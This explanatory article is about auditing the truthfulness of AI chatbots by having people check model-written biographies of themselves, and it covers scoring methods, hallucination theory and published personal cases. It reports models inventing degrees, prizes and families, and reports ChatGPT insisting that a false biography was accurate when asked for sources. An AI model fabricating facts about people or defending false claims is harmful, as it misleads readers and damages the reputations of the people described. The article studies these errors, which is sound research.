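# Using people's knowledge of their own lives to audit the truthfulness of AI models

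## Using a person's own life as a test of a model

A self-audit is a test in which people ask an AI model about themselves and mark what is true and what is false in the answer. The models are large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT that learn patterns from huge collections of text and then compose answers a piece at a time. They write fluently whether or not the content is true. Researchers usually call the false statements hallucinations. To count them, researchers need a ground truth, a set of answers they take as correct. For a famous person, an encyclopedia article can serve. Most people have no such article, and the best source on where they studied or whom they worked for is the subject, the person the answer is about.

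The term comes from privacy research. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) uses it for people checking what a model connects with their name, much as they would look themselves up in a search engine. The same exercise can measure truthfulness, because the person knows which answers are wrong.

People often struggle to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025),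 evaluators also recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and fluent. People are better placed to catch errors about their own lives. Lin (2023), in *Errors From ChatGPT*, had read many reports of ChatGPT's errors but grasped their scale only after asking it about his own professional record.

### The procedure

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for scoring biographies by checking them against Wikipedia. A self-audit follows the same steps, using the subject's knowledge of their own life instead of Wikipedia.

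1. The subject asks the model for a biography, giving a name and just enough context to pick out the right person. Min and colleagues simply wrote "Tell me a bio of" and the name.
2. If the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know, the subject records an abstention.
3. Otherwise someone splits the text into claims. A claim is one statement small enough to be simply true or false, such as a birth year.
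4. The subject marks each claim true, false or undecidable. Praise and opinion usually fall into the last group.
5. The subject counts the marks.

The product is a subject-verified biography. If T claims are true and F are false, then

precision = T / (T + F)

error rate = F / (T + F)

Neither formula includes undecidable claims, so precision and error rate add up to one. Min and colleagues score a model over many biographies by averaging the precision of its answers, excluding those in which it abstained. A biography with five claims therefore counts as much as one with fifty.

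Marking each claim separately is tedious, but it matters even when the judge is an expert. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to check answers about papers they had written. The answers came from a fairly small open-source model that drew on passages from the papers. Without a checklist, only one of the ten noticed invented citation details, because the errors were in the scientist's own name. When a checklist included this kind of error, at least five found it.

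### A worked example

In April 2023 Gareth Saunders, a priest in the Scottish Episcopal Church, asked ChatGPT who he was, describing himself as a Scottish man who used to work at the University of St Andrews. In *This is who ChatGPT thinks I am*, Saunders (2023) published the reply with his verdict after each statement. He does not give the model version, but Min and colleagues list that spring's ChatGPT as a system without web search.

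The model's reply correctly described Saunders as a writer, a podcaster and a St Andrews graduate. It also falsely credited him with a doctorate in theology from Durham, two books, three academic posts, a university chaplaincy and programmes on BBC Radio Scotland. He counted 9 correct facts and 12 incorrect ones, an error rate of 57 percent.

His own marks give a slightly different total. They come to 9 "yes" and 13 "no", plus one claim that he let pass and one that he declined to judge. The one he let pass was "Anglican priest", which he corrected to Scottish Episcopalian before conceding the point (fairly, since his church belongs to the Anglican Communion). The one he declined to judge was a compliment about his engaging approach. The error rate then depends on some decisions that have nothing to do with his life:

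| Counting rule | True | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders's stated totals | 9 | 12 | 57% |
| His marks, leaving out the two unclear claims | 9 | 13 | 59% |
| The same, with "Anglican priest" as true | 10 | 13 | 57% |
| The same, with "Anglican priest" as false | 9 | 14 | 61% |
| Unclear claims, repeats and facts from the question left out | 6 | 12 | 67% |

The last row excludes four of the reply's claims. The reply twice called Saunders a writer and twice put him in broadcasting, so each of those claims counts once. It also twice said he had a job at St Andrews, which doesn't count because his question had already supplied that information. Three of the excluded claims were true and one was false, so removing them raises the error rate by eight points.

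The tester must also choose how finely to split the text into claims. Saunders put a single "no" against the claim that he hosted shows "on BBC Radio Scotland and other platforms". He does podcast, so the part about other platforms may well be true, and a finer split would then give one true claim and one false one. A finer split could also add errors. If he has no doctorate, then "has a PhD", "in theology" and "from Durham" are three errors where he counted one. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured the effect on a large scale by running several splitting methods on the same set of model-written biographies. The coarsest method produced 20 claims per biography that were faithful to the text, and the finest produced 42. The precision scores also changed with the method.

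Undecidable claims can move a score even further. In *FactReasoner* (2025), one small model checked a set of biographies by several methods. When it had to call every claim supported or unsupported, average precision was 0.76. A method that also allowed "undecided" gave 0.64, because the roughly eight undecided claims in each biography stayed in the denominator. Without them, precision would have been about 0.9. None of these figures is the correct one, and a reader can interpret them only if the number of undecided claims is reported too.

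When a claim is half true, Min and colleagues advise splitting it rather than marking it "partly true", because judges disagree about what that mark covers. Splitting does not help when the problem is vagueness. Staufer and Morehouse's automatic scoring counted "Japan" as a wrong answer for the home of the painter Hokusai because the reference answer was Uraga, a district of one Japanese city. It also rejected "doctorate" where the reference had "Doctor of Philosophy". A living subject would accept "doctorate", which is an advantage over matching text. "Japan" is harder to judge, but the sensible rule is probably to call a claim true if it is true at the level of detail it gives. The annotators in *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, record no hallucination when a model answers cautiously, but they do record one when it gives an evasive answer with phrases such as "many people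 believe". Whoever runs a self-audit should settle the rules for vague and cautious answers before seeing any answers.

### What precision leaves out

A model can raise its precision by writing little, since even a vague answer can be true. Suppose one model makes two claims about a subject, both true, and another makes 24, of which 18 are true. The first has a precision of 100 percent and the second 75 percent, though the second has given nine times as many true facts. Abstaining on every hard case also raises a model's precision, because the average excludes abstentions.

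Real models differ a great deal in how many claims they make. Min and colleagues found very similar precision for two open models of early 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna, at equal size, but Vicuna's biographies averaged about 51 claims and Alpaca's about 17. Padding can raise precision just as brevity can. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden which repeats ten times that he is a human has perfect precision, and they show that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily pass 80 percent. They propose discarding claims that repeat one another or would be true of almost anybody, then scoring the rest.

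Another remedy is to combine precision with a measure of detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one such score, F1@K. Here K is the number of true claims that one would expect from a good answer. Recall@K is the number of true claims divided by K, with a ceiling of one, and

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

With K set at 20, the two-claim model above has a recall of 0.1 and a score of 0.18, while the model that makes more claims has a recall of 0.9 and a score of 0.82. The weakness of this score is that it depends on K. Twenty facts may be a modest number to expect about a senator but far too many for a nurse who is barely mentioned online. For self-audits, it seems better to follow the simpler advice of Min and colleagues and report precision together with the share of abstentions and the average number of claims.

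All of this assumes that the subject's marks are correct. Two further rates describe how good a judge is, whether the judge is the subject or a stranger. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the judge marks as false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the judge marks as false. In a biography of 30 claims, 10 of them false, a stranger who marks 3 of the false claims and 4 of the true ones as false has a detection rate of 30 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and would report 7 errors. A subject who catches 9 of the false claims and rejects one true claim would report 10, which is the right total only because the two mistakes cancel out. Someone who knows both rates can correct the raw count.

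### Stored, inferred and retrieved facts

A true claim in a biography can have three origins, and an error rate means something different for each.

The model may have stored the fact in training. Li and Shi (2026) tested for this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* by asking 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other named things, with no web search. Each question gave a name and a short description, and invited the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. A model got credit only for a specific, hard-to-guess fact that was true of exactly that person or thing and did not follow from the description. A fluent account of a namesake scored zero. The models scored 2 percent or less on invented people included as a check, so the rule lets few lucky guesses through.

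By that standard, Saunders's biography contains less information about him than its nine correct facts suggest. Somebody who worked at St Andrews may easily have studied there, and "has written for a variety of publications" fits many university staff. But nothing in his question hinted that he was a priest, so that detail probably came from stored text about him. Many of the errors, such as the theology doctorate, the chaplaincy and the lectureship in practical theology, look like elaborations of "priest" and "university".

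Such elaborations are inferences, the second origin, and some of them are correct. A guessable attribute, such as sex or native language, is a fact that one can often get right from a name or from what is common. An open-valued attribute, such as an employer or a parent's name, has many possible values and few clues to the right one. Current models infer well from names alone. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people by race or ethnicity as accurately when their surnames were missing from the US Census list as when they were on it, which recall of well-known names could hardly explain. Staufer (2025) writes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people into broad groups, which helps with guessable attributes but not with personal details.

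Changing the name is one way to tell whether a model has stored facts about a person or is inferring them. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models rated job applicants whose files held little information. Giving an applicant the exact name of a prominent public figure raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using only the first name or surname, or a slightly altered name, had almost no effect, so the increase came from what the models had stored about the public figure. Subjects can use this method by asking the same questions about an invented person with a similar name. Any answers that still match the subject's own life were guesses. Staufer and Morehouse used 100 invented names as a baseline in this way.

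The third origin is the web. When an assistant searches before it answers, a self-audit tests whether it found the right pages, distinguished between people with the same name and summarised correctly. Search does not rule out name conflation, which is mixing up facts about people who share a name. Nor does it guarantee accuracy. PerplexityAI, the only system with a search engine that Min and colleagues scored by hand in 2023, reached a precision of only 71.5 percent, partly because it copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. An assistant may also ask the user for details before it searches. In *What ChatGPT Says About Me*, Austin (2025) reports that ChatGPT asked for his profession, age and employer before researching him. He provided them, so those facts can no longer count in the model's favour.

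An assistant's saved memory of past chats can ruin a self-audit. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on earlier conversations, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it may use what it finds there to word a web search. A subject who asks "who am I?" from a personal account may get back only what he or she typed last month. OpenAI offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" setting that leaves this material out, but the subject has to choose it before the conversation starts. To test facts stored in the model itself, the subject must also turn off web search.

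Even in a clean test, the subject may be a poor judge. People forget dates, never learned some facts about their own families, and may have reasons to reject a true claim or accept a false but flattering one. It is also unclear whether an error rate from biographies predicts error rates in medicine, law or history, where the same reader could not have spotted the errors.

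## Why models make more errors about little-documented people

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small self-audit using the birthday of its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. On 11 May 2025, Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

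Two days earlier, they had asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and none got the title or the year right.

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
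| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three invented titles are plausible for a machine learning specialist, so a reader who did not know Kalai would have little reason to doubt them. The false birthdays are easier to catch, because anyone who asks three times and gets three different dates can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing the true one.

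### How much a model has to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors with a theorem about base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not gone through the later training that turns them into assistants. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern. A birthday is an example, since a person's job, country and parents give no clue to it.

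Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and three give the birthdays of three nurses who each appear once, in an obituary. A fact that appears exactly once is a singleton, so singletons make up 30 percent of this corpus. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, due to Alan Turing, that uses the share of singletons in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. Statisticians call that chance the missing mass. Here, the next question about a birthday has roughly a 30 percent chance of being about someone absent from the corpus. A model that answers such a question has one chance in 365 of being right.

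A model could memorise all three dates, so it need not make any errors about the nurses themselves. Their share matters because it indicates how many people like them the corpus leaves out.

The full theorem also allows for training texts in which somebody replies "I don't know". It uses these quantities:

- N is the number of training examples, each of them a question with a reply.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by N.
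- E is the number of possible wrong answers, taken from the question that has the fewest.
- err is the share of the model's replies that are false, when questions come up as often as they do in training.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If chance alone fixes the right answer to each question, then any training method will, with a probability of at least 99 percent, produce a model for which

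err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term on the right is tiny for birthdays, where E is 364. The third allows for sampling noise and shrinks as the corpus grows. The term δ is the difference between how often the model produces replies to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those same replies appear in the real text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a minimal test for a weather forecaster, whose average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. They argue that pretraining makes δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

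They also prove that some calibrated models come close to the limit, with an error of at most sr − sr/(E + 1) + 13/√N when every question has the same number of wrong answers. If 20 percent of the training examples are singletons and δ is zero, the two formulas give these results for birthdays.

| Training examples | Lowest possible share of false replies | Share that some calibrated model can achieve |
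|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit (the formula is negative) | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by writing that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect errors on at least 20 percent of them. This is a good approximation for very large collections of facts.

The theorem gives no useful lower bound on errors about guessable attributes. If a question has only two possible answers, E is 1 and the second term alone subtracts 200 percentage points from the bound. The theorem also assumes that chance alone determines the answer, which isn't true of a person's native language. The first version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), similarly assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. Its model has no questions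 or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. The theory therefore predicts errors only about open-valued attributes of people who rarely appear in text.

The theory does not explain errors about Kalai's dissertation title as well. Authors, libraries and journals repeat the titles of publications, so few should be singletons, yet language models are well known for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate is only a lower limit on the error rate, which can be much higher.

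### Abstaining instead of guessing

The theorem does not make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, do sums on a calculator, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would make no errors but would be badly calibrated. If the training texts answer nine questions in ten, a model that always replies "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9, and the formula no longer requires any errors.

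Later training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses no points by guessing. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on many subjects. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 percent of questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate.

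For their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 at their default settings. They then tried a simple consistency check, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy they report and from a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

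| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1% | 61 / 9 / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7% | 42 / 14 / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4% | 36 / 15 / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33% | 34 / 20 / 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so all four models lost accuracy, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

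When Kalai and colleagues told the models in advance the scoring for errors and abstentions, the check helped at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models still answered too readily at the higher penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, each model would have scored better by never answering.

A consistency check works on errors like the three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai, because the model generates a new guess each time. It should work less well when something leads a model to repeat the same false answer.

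### Familiar names, shared names and old facts

To decline a question when it should, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about a name by default, and that internal signals for a familiar name switch this default off. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiarity signals, the model made up an answer about Batkin. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, had already reported comparable signals in Google's Gemma 2 models.

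A model can recognize a name while having stored few facts about the person, even when researchers have not altered its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. The likely explanation is that the model had not stored the titles of his papers, but his name was familiar enough to stop it from declining to answer. If so, the people most at risk of false answers may be those whose names appear fairly often in the training text but with few details, such as academics, local officials and minor authors. A model is more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked about someone who is absent from that text.

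Shared names cause another kind of error. The singleton theorem assumes that each question refers to one person, but a name often refers to several. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The model described this person as a New Zealand singer, noted that it had little information, and suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. It then gave the soprano's birth year, birthplace and career. An automatic checker gave the reply a factuality score of 0.67 out of 1, since most of its claims are true of Kiri Te Kanawa. This model disclosed the switch, but when a model doesn't, the reader gets a consistent, well-documented biography of the wrong person.

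Some facts also go out of date. The theorem assumes one permanent right answer, which is true of birthdays but not of employers, addresses or marriages. Suppose five old web pages name a nurse's former hospital and one newer page names her current one. A model that reproduces the pattern of its training text will usually name the former hospital, and will probably give the same answer if asked again. When a famous person changes jobs, hundreds of new pages soon outnumber the old ones, but there may never be a second page that names the nurse's new hospital.

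### What web search changes

An assistant that searches the web depends less on what the model has stored and more on which pages exist. Searching nearly always improves answers about famous people. For someone with little written about them, the search may find nothing, a ten-year-old page, or a page about someone else with the same name. An answer based on the wrong person's page can include a genuine citation, which makes it more convincing than an unsupported guess.

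Kalai and colleagues add that search does not remove the incentive to guess. Some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, are not on the web. When a search finds no clear answer, a model trained on right-or-wrong scoring still does better on such tests by guessing.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations when they could search.

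| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major false claim | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking made about a third as many false claims as its predecessor o3, while giving nearly as many true ones. These are low error rates, but they come from whatever people happened to ask ChatGPT, not from questions about obscure individuals. It would be a mistake to apply them to a biography of the nurse.

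*WildHallucinations* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested 15 models on people, places and other things that users had mentioned to chatbots. About half of these had no Wikipedia page, and the models made more errors about them. Giving the same models search results reduced the errors only slightly. Search tools have improved a lot since then, but they still cannot find information about a person that nobody has published.

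### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) is still the usual method for scoring biographies. In its human evaluation, three systems each wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia articles. InstructGPT helped split the text into claims, which annotators then checked. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) gives the resulting precision as 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT, and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Min and colleagues also found that precision was lower for more obscure people in all three systems.

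That decline is the most direct evidence that models do worse on little-documented people, but it has two possible causes. The models may have made more false claims about obscure people. They also have shorter Wikipedia articles, which confirm fewer of the true claims about them. An annotator who can only mark a claim as supported or unsupported cannot tell a false claim from a true one that is missing from Wikipedia, but the person it describes could.

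FActScore rests on assumptions that make the problem worse for obscure people. Lage and Ostermann list three:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim matters equally.
- The source does not contradict itself.

These are fair approximations for a head of state with a long, closely watched article, but a claim about a minor figure whose article has only four sentences often falls somewhere between supported and unsupported.

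Researchers now mostly run FActScore automatically. A model splits the text into claims, a search program picks the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a second model labels the claim true or false. The choice of models greatly affects the scores. Lage and Ostermann compared their own version, which uses only open models, with two versions by Min and colleagues on the same sets of biographies.

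| Writer of the biographies | Precision, ChatGPT as judge | Precision, Llama-based judge | Precision, open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

The scorers rank ten models almost identically, with correlations above 0.99, but their estimates of how much of GPT-4's writing is true differ by 23 points. Automatic scores of this kind can therefore be used to rank models, but they are poor evidence of how often a model is wrong.

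Newer studies of biographies still use fairly old or small models. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tested six such models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on Min and colleagues' 183 names. Precision ranged from 6 to 14 percent. The same models reached 29 to 39 percent on another set of questions about 38 topics, though the evidence for those came from Google Search instead of Wikipedia. In every subject, the largest group of claims had no support in the evidence, while a smaller group contradicted it. Contradictions were most common in biographies.

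Jafari and colleagues also measured recall, the share of facts in the retrieved documents that a biography covered, and found it was 3 to 11 percent. The models left out most of what Wikipedia contained about these people and added a great deal that it did not.

### PersonQA

Short questions avoid the need to split text into claims. OpenAI uses them in PersonQA, an internal test of questions and publicly available facts about people. In April 2025 it published results for three models, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog in *21st April 2025* (Willison, 2025). The older o1 had an accuracy of 47 percent and a hallucination rate of 16 percent. The newer o3 had 59 and 33 percent, and the smaller o4-mini had 36 and 48 percent.

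If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no answer to 37 percent and o3 to only 8 percent. Among the questions they answered, o1 was wrong on 25 percent, o3 on 36 percent and o4-mini on 57 percent. Many commentators concluded that newer models hallucinated more. By this reckoning o3 was worse than o1, but by less than the doubling that made the headlines. Much of the reported increase came from o3 answering questions that o1 would have left unanswered.

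Willison says OpenAI seems to have shared no further details of the test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how obscure the people in it are, and this could change the result more than the choice of model. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5 and its rivals are more recent and come from public questions, but they combine questions about people with questions on other subjects.

### True claims without a source and false claims with one

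All these tests use documents as the ground truth, so a true claim can count as an error because nobody has published it, and a false claim can count as correct because the document contains the same mistake.

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of documents matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for biographies of people with Wikipedia articles, and checked each claim first against ten web search results and then against the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For the same biographies, average precision (the share of claims supported) was 35 percent with the web and 14 percent with Wikipedia. Jafari and colleagues report 8 percent for the same model, with a smaller group of names and their own way of retrieving evidence. Readers could conclude that the model gets about a third or about a twelfth of its claims right, depending on which figure they see.

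Two of the researchers on Amatya's team then checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 percent of the claims that the web-based scorer had accepted, but only 65 percent of its rejections. More than a third of the supposed errors in this sample were therefore claims that the evidence did support. The sample was balanced between kinds of claim, so the figure does not carry over to a typical biography, but it shows which way the scorer leans. (A small set of human labels can also correct a large set of automatic ones, if statisticians choose the sample well.)

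Even this hand check could not confirm a true claim that had never been published. The annotators had to judge from the search results alone, ignoring anything they knew themselves, and they counted a claim as unsupported when the results did not settle it. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to produce Kalai's true birthday, a checker without a source would have rejected that too, but Kalai would have known it was right. This will happen more often with people whose lives are more private, which is one reason to ask ordinary people directly, as Staufer and Morehouse did.

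False claims that a source supports push the score in the other direction. Models reproduce errors from their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, and that text may well include the article a scorer later uses as evidence. If an encyclopedia has the wrong birth year for a minor composer, a model that repeats it gets a point and a model with the correct year loses one. Out-of-date sources have the same effect, since a checker who uses a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in 2026 will mark someone's former employer as correct and their current one as wrong.

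Missing sources are probably a more common problem for obscure people than false ones, so document-based scores are likely to overstate how often models are wrong about them. But false sources are harder to discover, because there may be no second document to contradict the first. The composer, if still alive, can supply the correct year.

### Filler and one-word answers

Claims can also be true and well sourced but useless. Amatya and colleagues found this problem when they tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual. They applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with the original model on 490 biographies and on general questions. None gave a substantial improvement, and some had raised scores in ways unrelated to accuracy.

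A model can earn a high factuality score with filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with one of the methods replied that it was not sure it had any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous ones. The reply contained nothing about Suarez, yet it scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. For another unfamiliar name, the model explained the origins of the first name and surname, and scored 0.75. Both replies were effectively abstentions, but the scorer treated them as accurate biographies.

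Filler of this kind appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from each model that answered at length, including the original. When Amatya and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. For the original model, it fell from 35 to 28 percent. The true drop may be smaller because the filter was too strict: human annotators judged only 55 percent of the claims it removed to be irrelevant.

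Another of the five methods produced the opposite problem. Its training rewarded short answers to quiz-style questions, and as a result the model's biographies were also short, averaging 0.6 claims per person. Its precision of 37 percent was the highest of the six models, but it gave only about 2 percent of the 20 facts expected of a good biography. On general questions, most of its answers contained no claims to check. Its precision there was 10 percent if those answers count as zero and 78 percent if they are excluded.

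The scorer also made the scores noisier by counting repeated claims and splitting text oddly. It gave separate credit to two almost identical statements that a woman was a community leader, and it accepted bare song titles as true claims about a singer. When run twice on the same biographies and answers, it produced the same list of claims less than half the time.

A person marking their own biography by hand would immediately strike out the lines about soil and climate as irrelevant. The relevance of a sentence about a former employer's history or a parent's career is harder to judge. Even with written rules, the two annotators on Amatya's team agreed on whether a claim was relevant only 84 percent of the time.

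## What people found when they asked chatbots about themselves

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, professional writers began asking it about themselves and publishing the results. Like a doctor's case report on a single patient, each account can establish that a kind of error exists, and it often suggests a cause. These accounts can't show how common the error is, because hardly anyone publishes an article when a chatbot gets their biography right.

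In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, the business author Josh Bernoff numbered 14 errors in ChatGPT's 142-word answer to "Who is Josh Bernoff?" He gives no date or model version, but the post appears to be from early 2023. Some of the errors overlap, such as a false Harvard MBA that he counts both as a degree he lacks and as a school he never attended. Counting each false degree once and excluding "well-known" as an opinion leaves 11 errors. He also confirms about five true claims, including his old job at Forrester Research, so roughly 70 percent of the claims were wrong.

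Daniel Russell, a computer scientist, asked ChatGPT-4 for a 500-word biography of "Daniel M. Russell, computer scientist from Google" and judged the result about 50 percent correct. When he asked again for accuracy and citations, many of the facts changed but the answer got no better, and the cited works often did not support the claims. Google's Bard replied that it did not have enough information about him. (Gemini was called Bard from March 2023 to February 2024, which roughly dates the test.) Russell thought Bard's reply was even worse than the half-false biography, since his name fills the first 26 results of a Google search. But it was less likely to mislead a reader who knew nothing about him.

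In *LLM-powered Biographies* (March 2023), the data scientist Eugene Yan compared six models without web access, using the prompt "Please write me a detailed biography of Eugene Yan, who goes by @eugeneyan."

- GPT-4 listed three degrees and five jobs. Only two of the jobs were right.
- GPT-3.5 correctly called him a data scientist, but gave him a start-up he never founded and a job at Google he never had.
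- OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 described a Canadian venture capitalist, and the original davinci produced a repetitive list of things one might like to know about him.
- Cohere's model described a travel photographer. Yan suspected that this was somebody else, perhaps a Eugene Yang.
- Claude 1.2 opened with a warning that it could not write a full biography, then listed some "general" facts. All were false except his Twitter handle, including that he had co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

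Four of the models named a total of six universities, none of which Yan had attended. Claude gave a warning but did not abstain, so a scorer would have to count its claims like any others.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The people who reported them did so because the errors were striking, and they all have more text about them online than most people do. The prompts also affect the results, since a request for 500 words encourages filler once a model runs out of facts. For *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (2026), Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents and a privacy group's complaints for cases of false personal data. They found very few documented cases, and in many of those the person had complained to the company or taken legal action. They believe that many more go unreported.

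### Better degrees, two children and an early death

The errors follow patterns, several of which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman described in Prospect in early 2023. He had asked ChatGPT for his biography many times, and it usually listed a master's degree from Harvard and sometimes a doctorate from MIT. He has taught at both universities but has only a bachelor's degree. He then asked friends, some of them notable academics, to ask for theirs. ChatGPT credited some with a MacArthur "genius grant" they had not won and several computer scientists with Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in computer science.

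Journalists at the news site Futurism had similar results from ChatGPT in 2023. Harrison Dupré reports in *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications* that ChatGPT, when asked "Who is Jon Christian?", first described the site's managing editor correctly, then falsely credited him with prizes and a teaching post at Columbia. It also falsely said that Harrison Dupré was educated at MIT and had written several influential books. The economist Gary Smith found only one correct fact in his generated biography, that he was a professor at Pomona College.

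Zuckerman calls this an "upgrade" and attributes it to the fact that most people with biographies online are impressive, so a model that continues the pattern will add impressive degrees and prizes. Bernoff's case suggests that "typical" may be a better word than "upgraded". He studied mathematics at Penn State and then in the doctoral programme at MIT. ChatGPT replaced this with classics at Harvard and an MBA, which is hardly more distinguished but is more usual for a business author. The co-author of his best-known book has two Harvard degrees, one of them an MBA, which may also have contributed to the error.

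The same explanation applies to families. Almost everyone in Zuckerman's group was described as having a spouse and two children, including people who were single, and so was Cohere's travel photographer. People who mention their families in a biography tend to be happily married, and few write that they live alone. This guess would be right for many people, so a self-audit that includes such claims partly measures how conventional the person's life is.

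When Zuckerman questioned ChatGPT about the marriage of a friend who had recently divorced, it replied that its "records" showed she had announced the divorce on her blog in 2019. He concluded that ChatGPT had no information about his friend and was only putting together plausible sentences. He does not say whether the blog post exists, and the model may have made up something that agreed with his question. A chatbot's reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether its original claim was true. According to Harrison Dupré, when the writer Bill Murray Jr. asked for the sources of a wildly false biography, ChatGPT replied that the biography was accurate.

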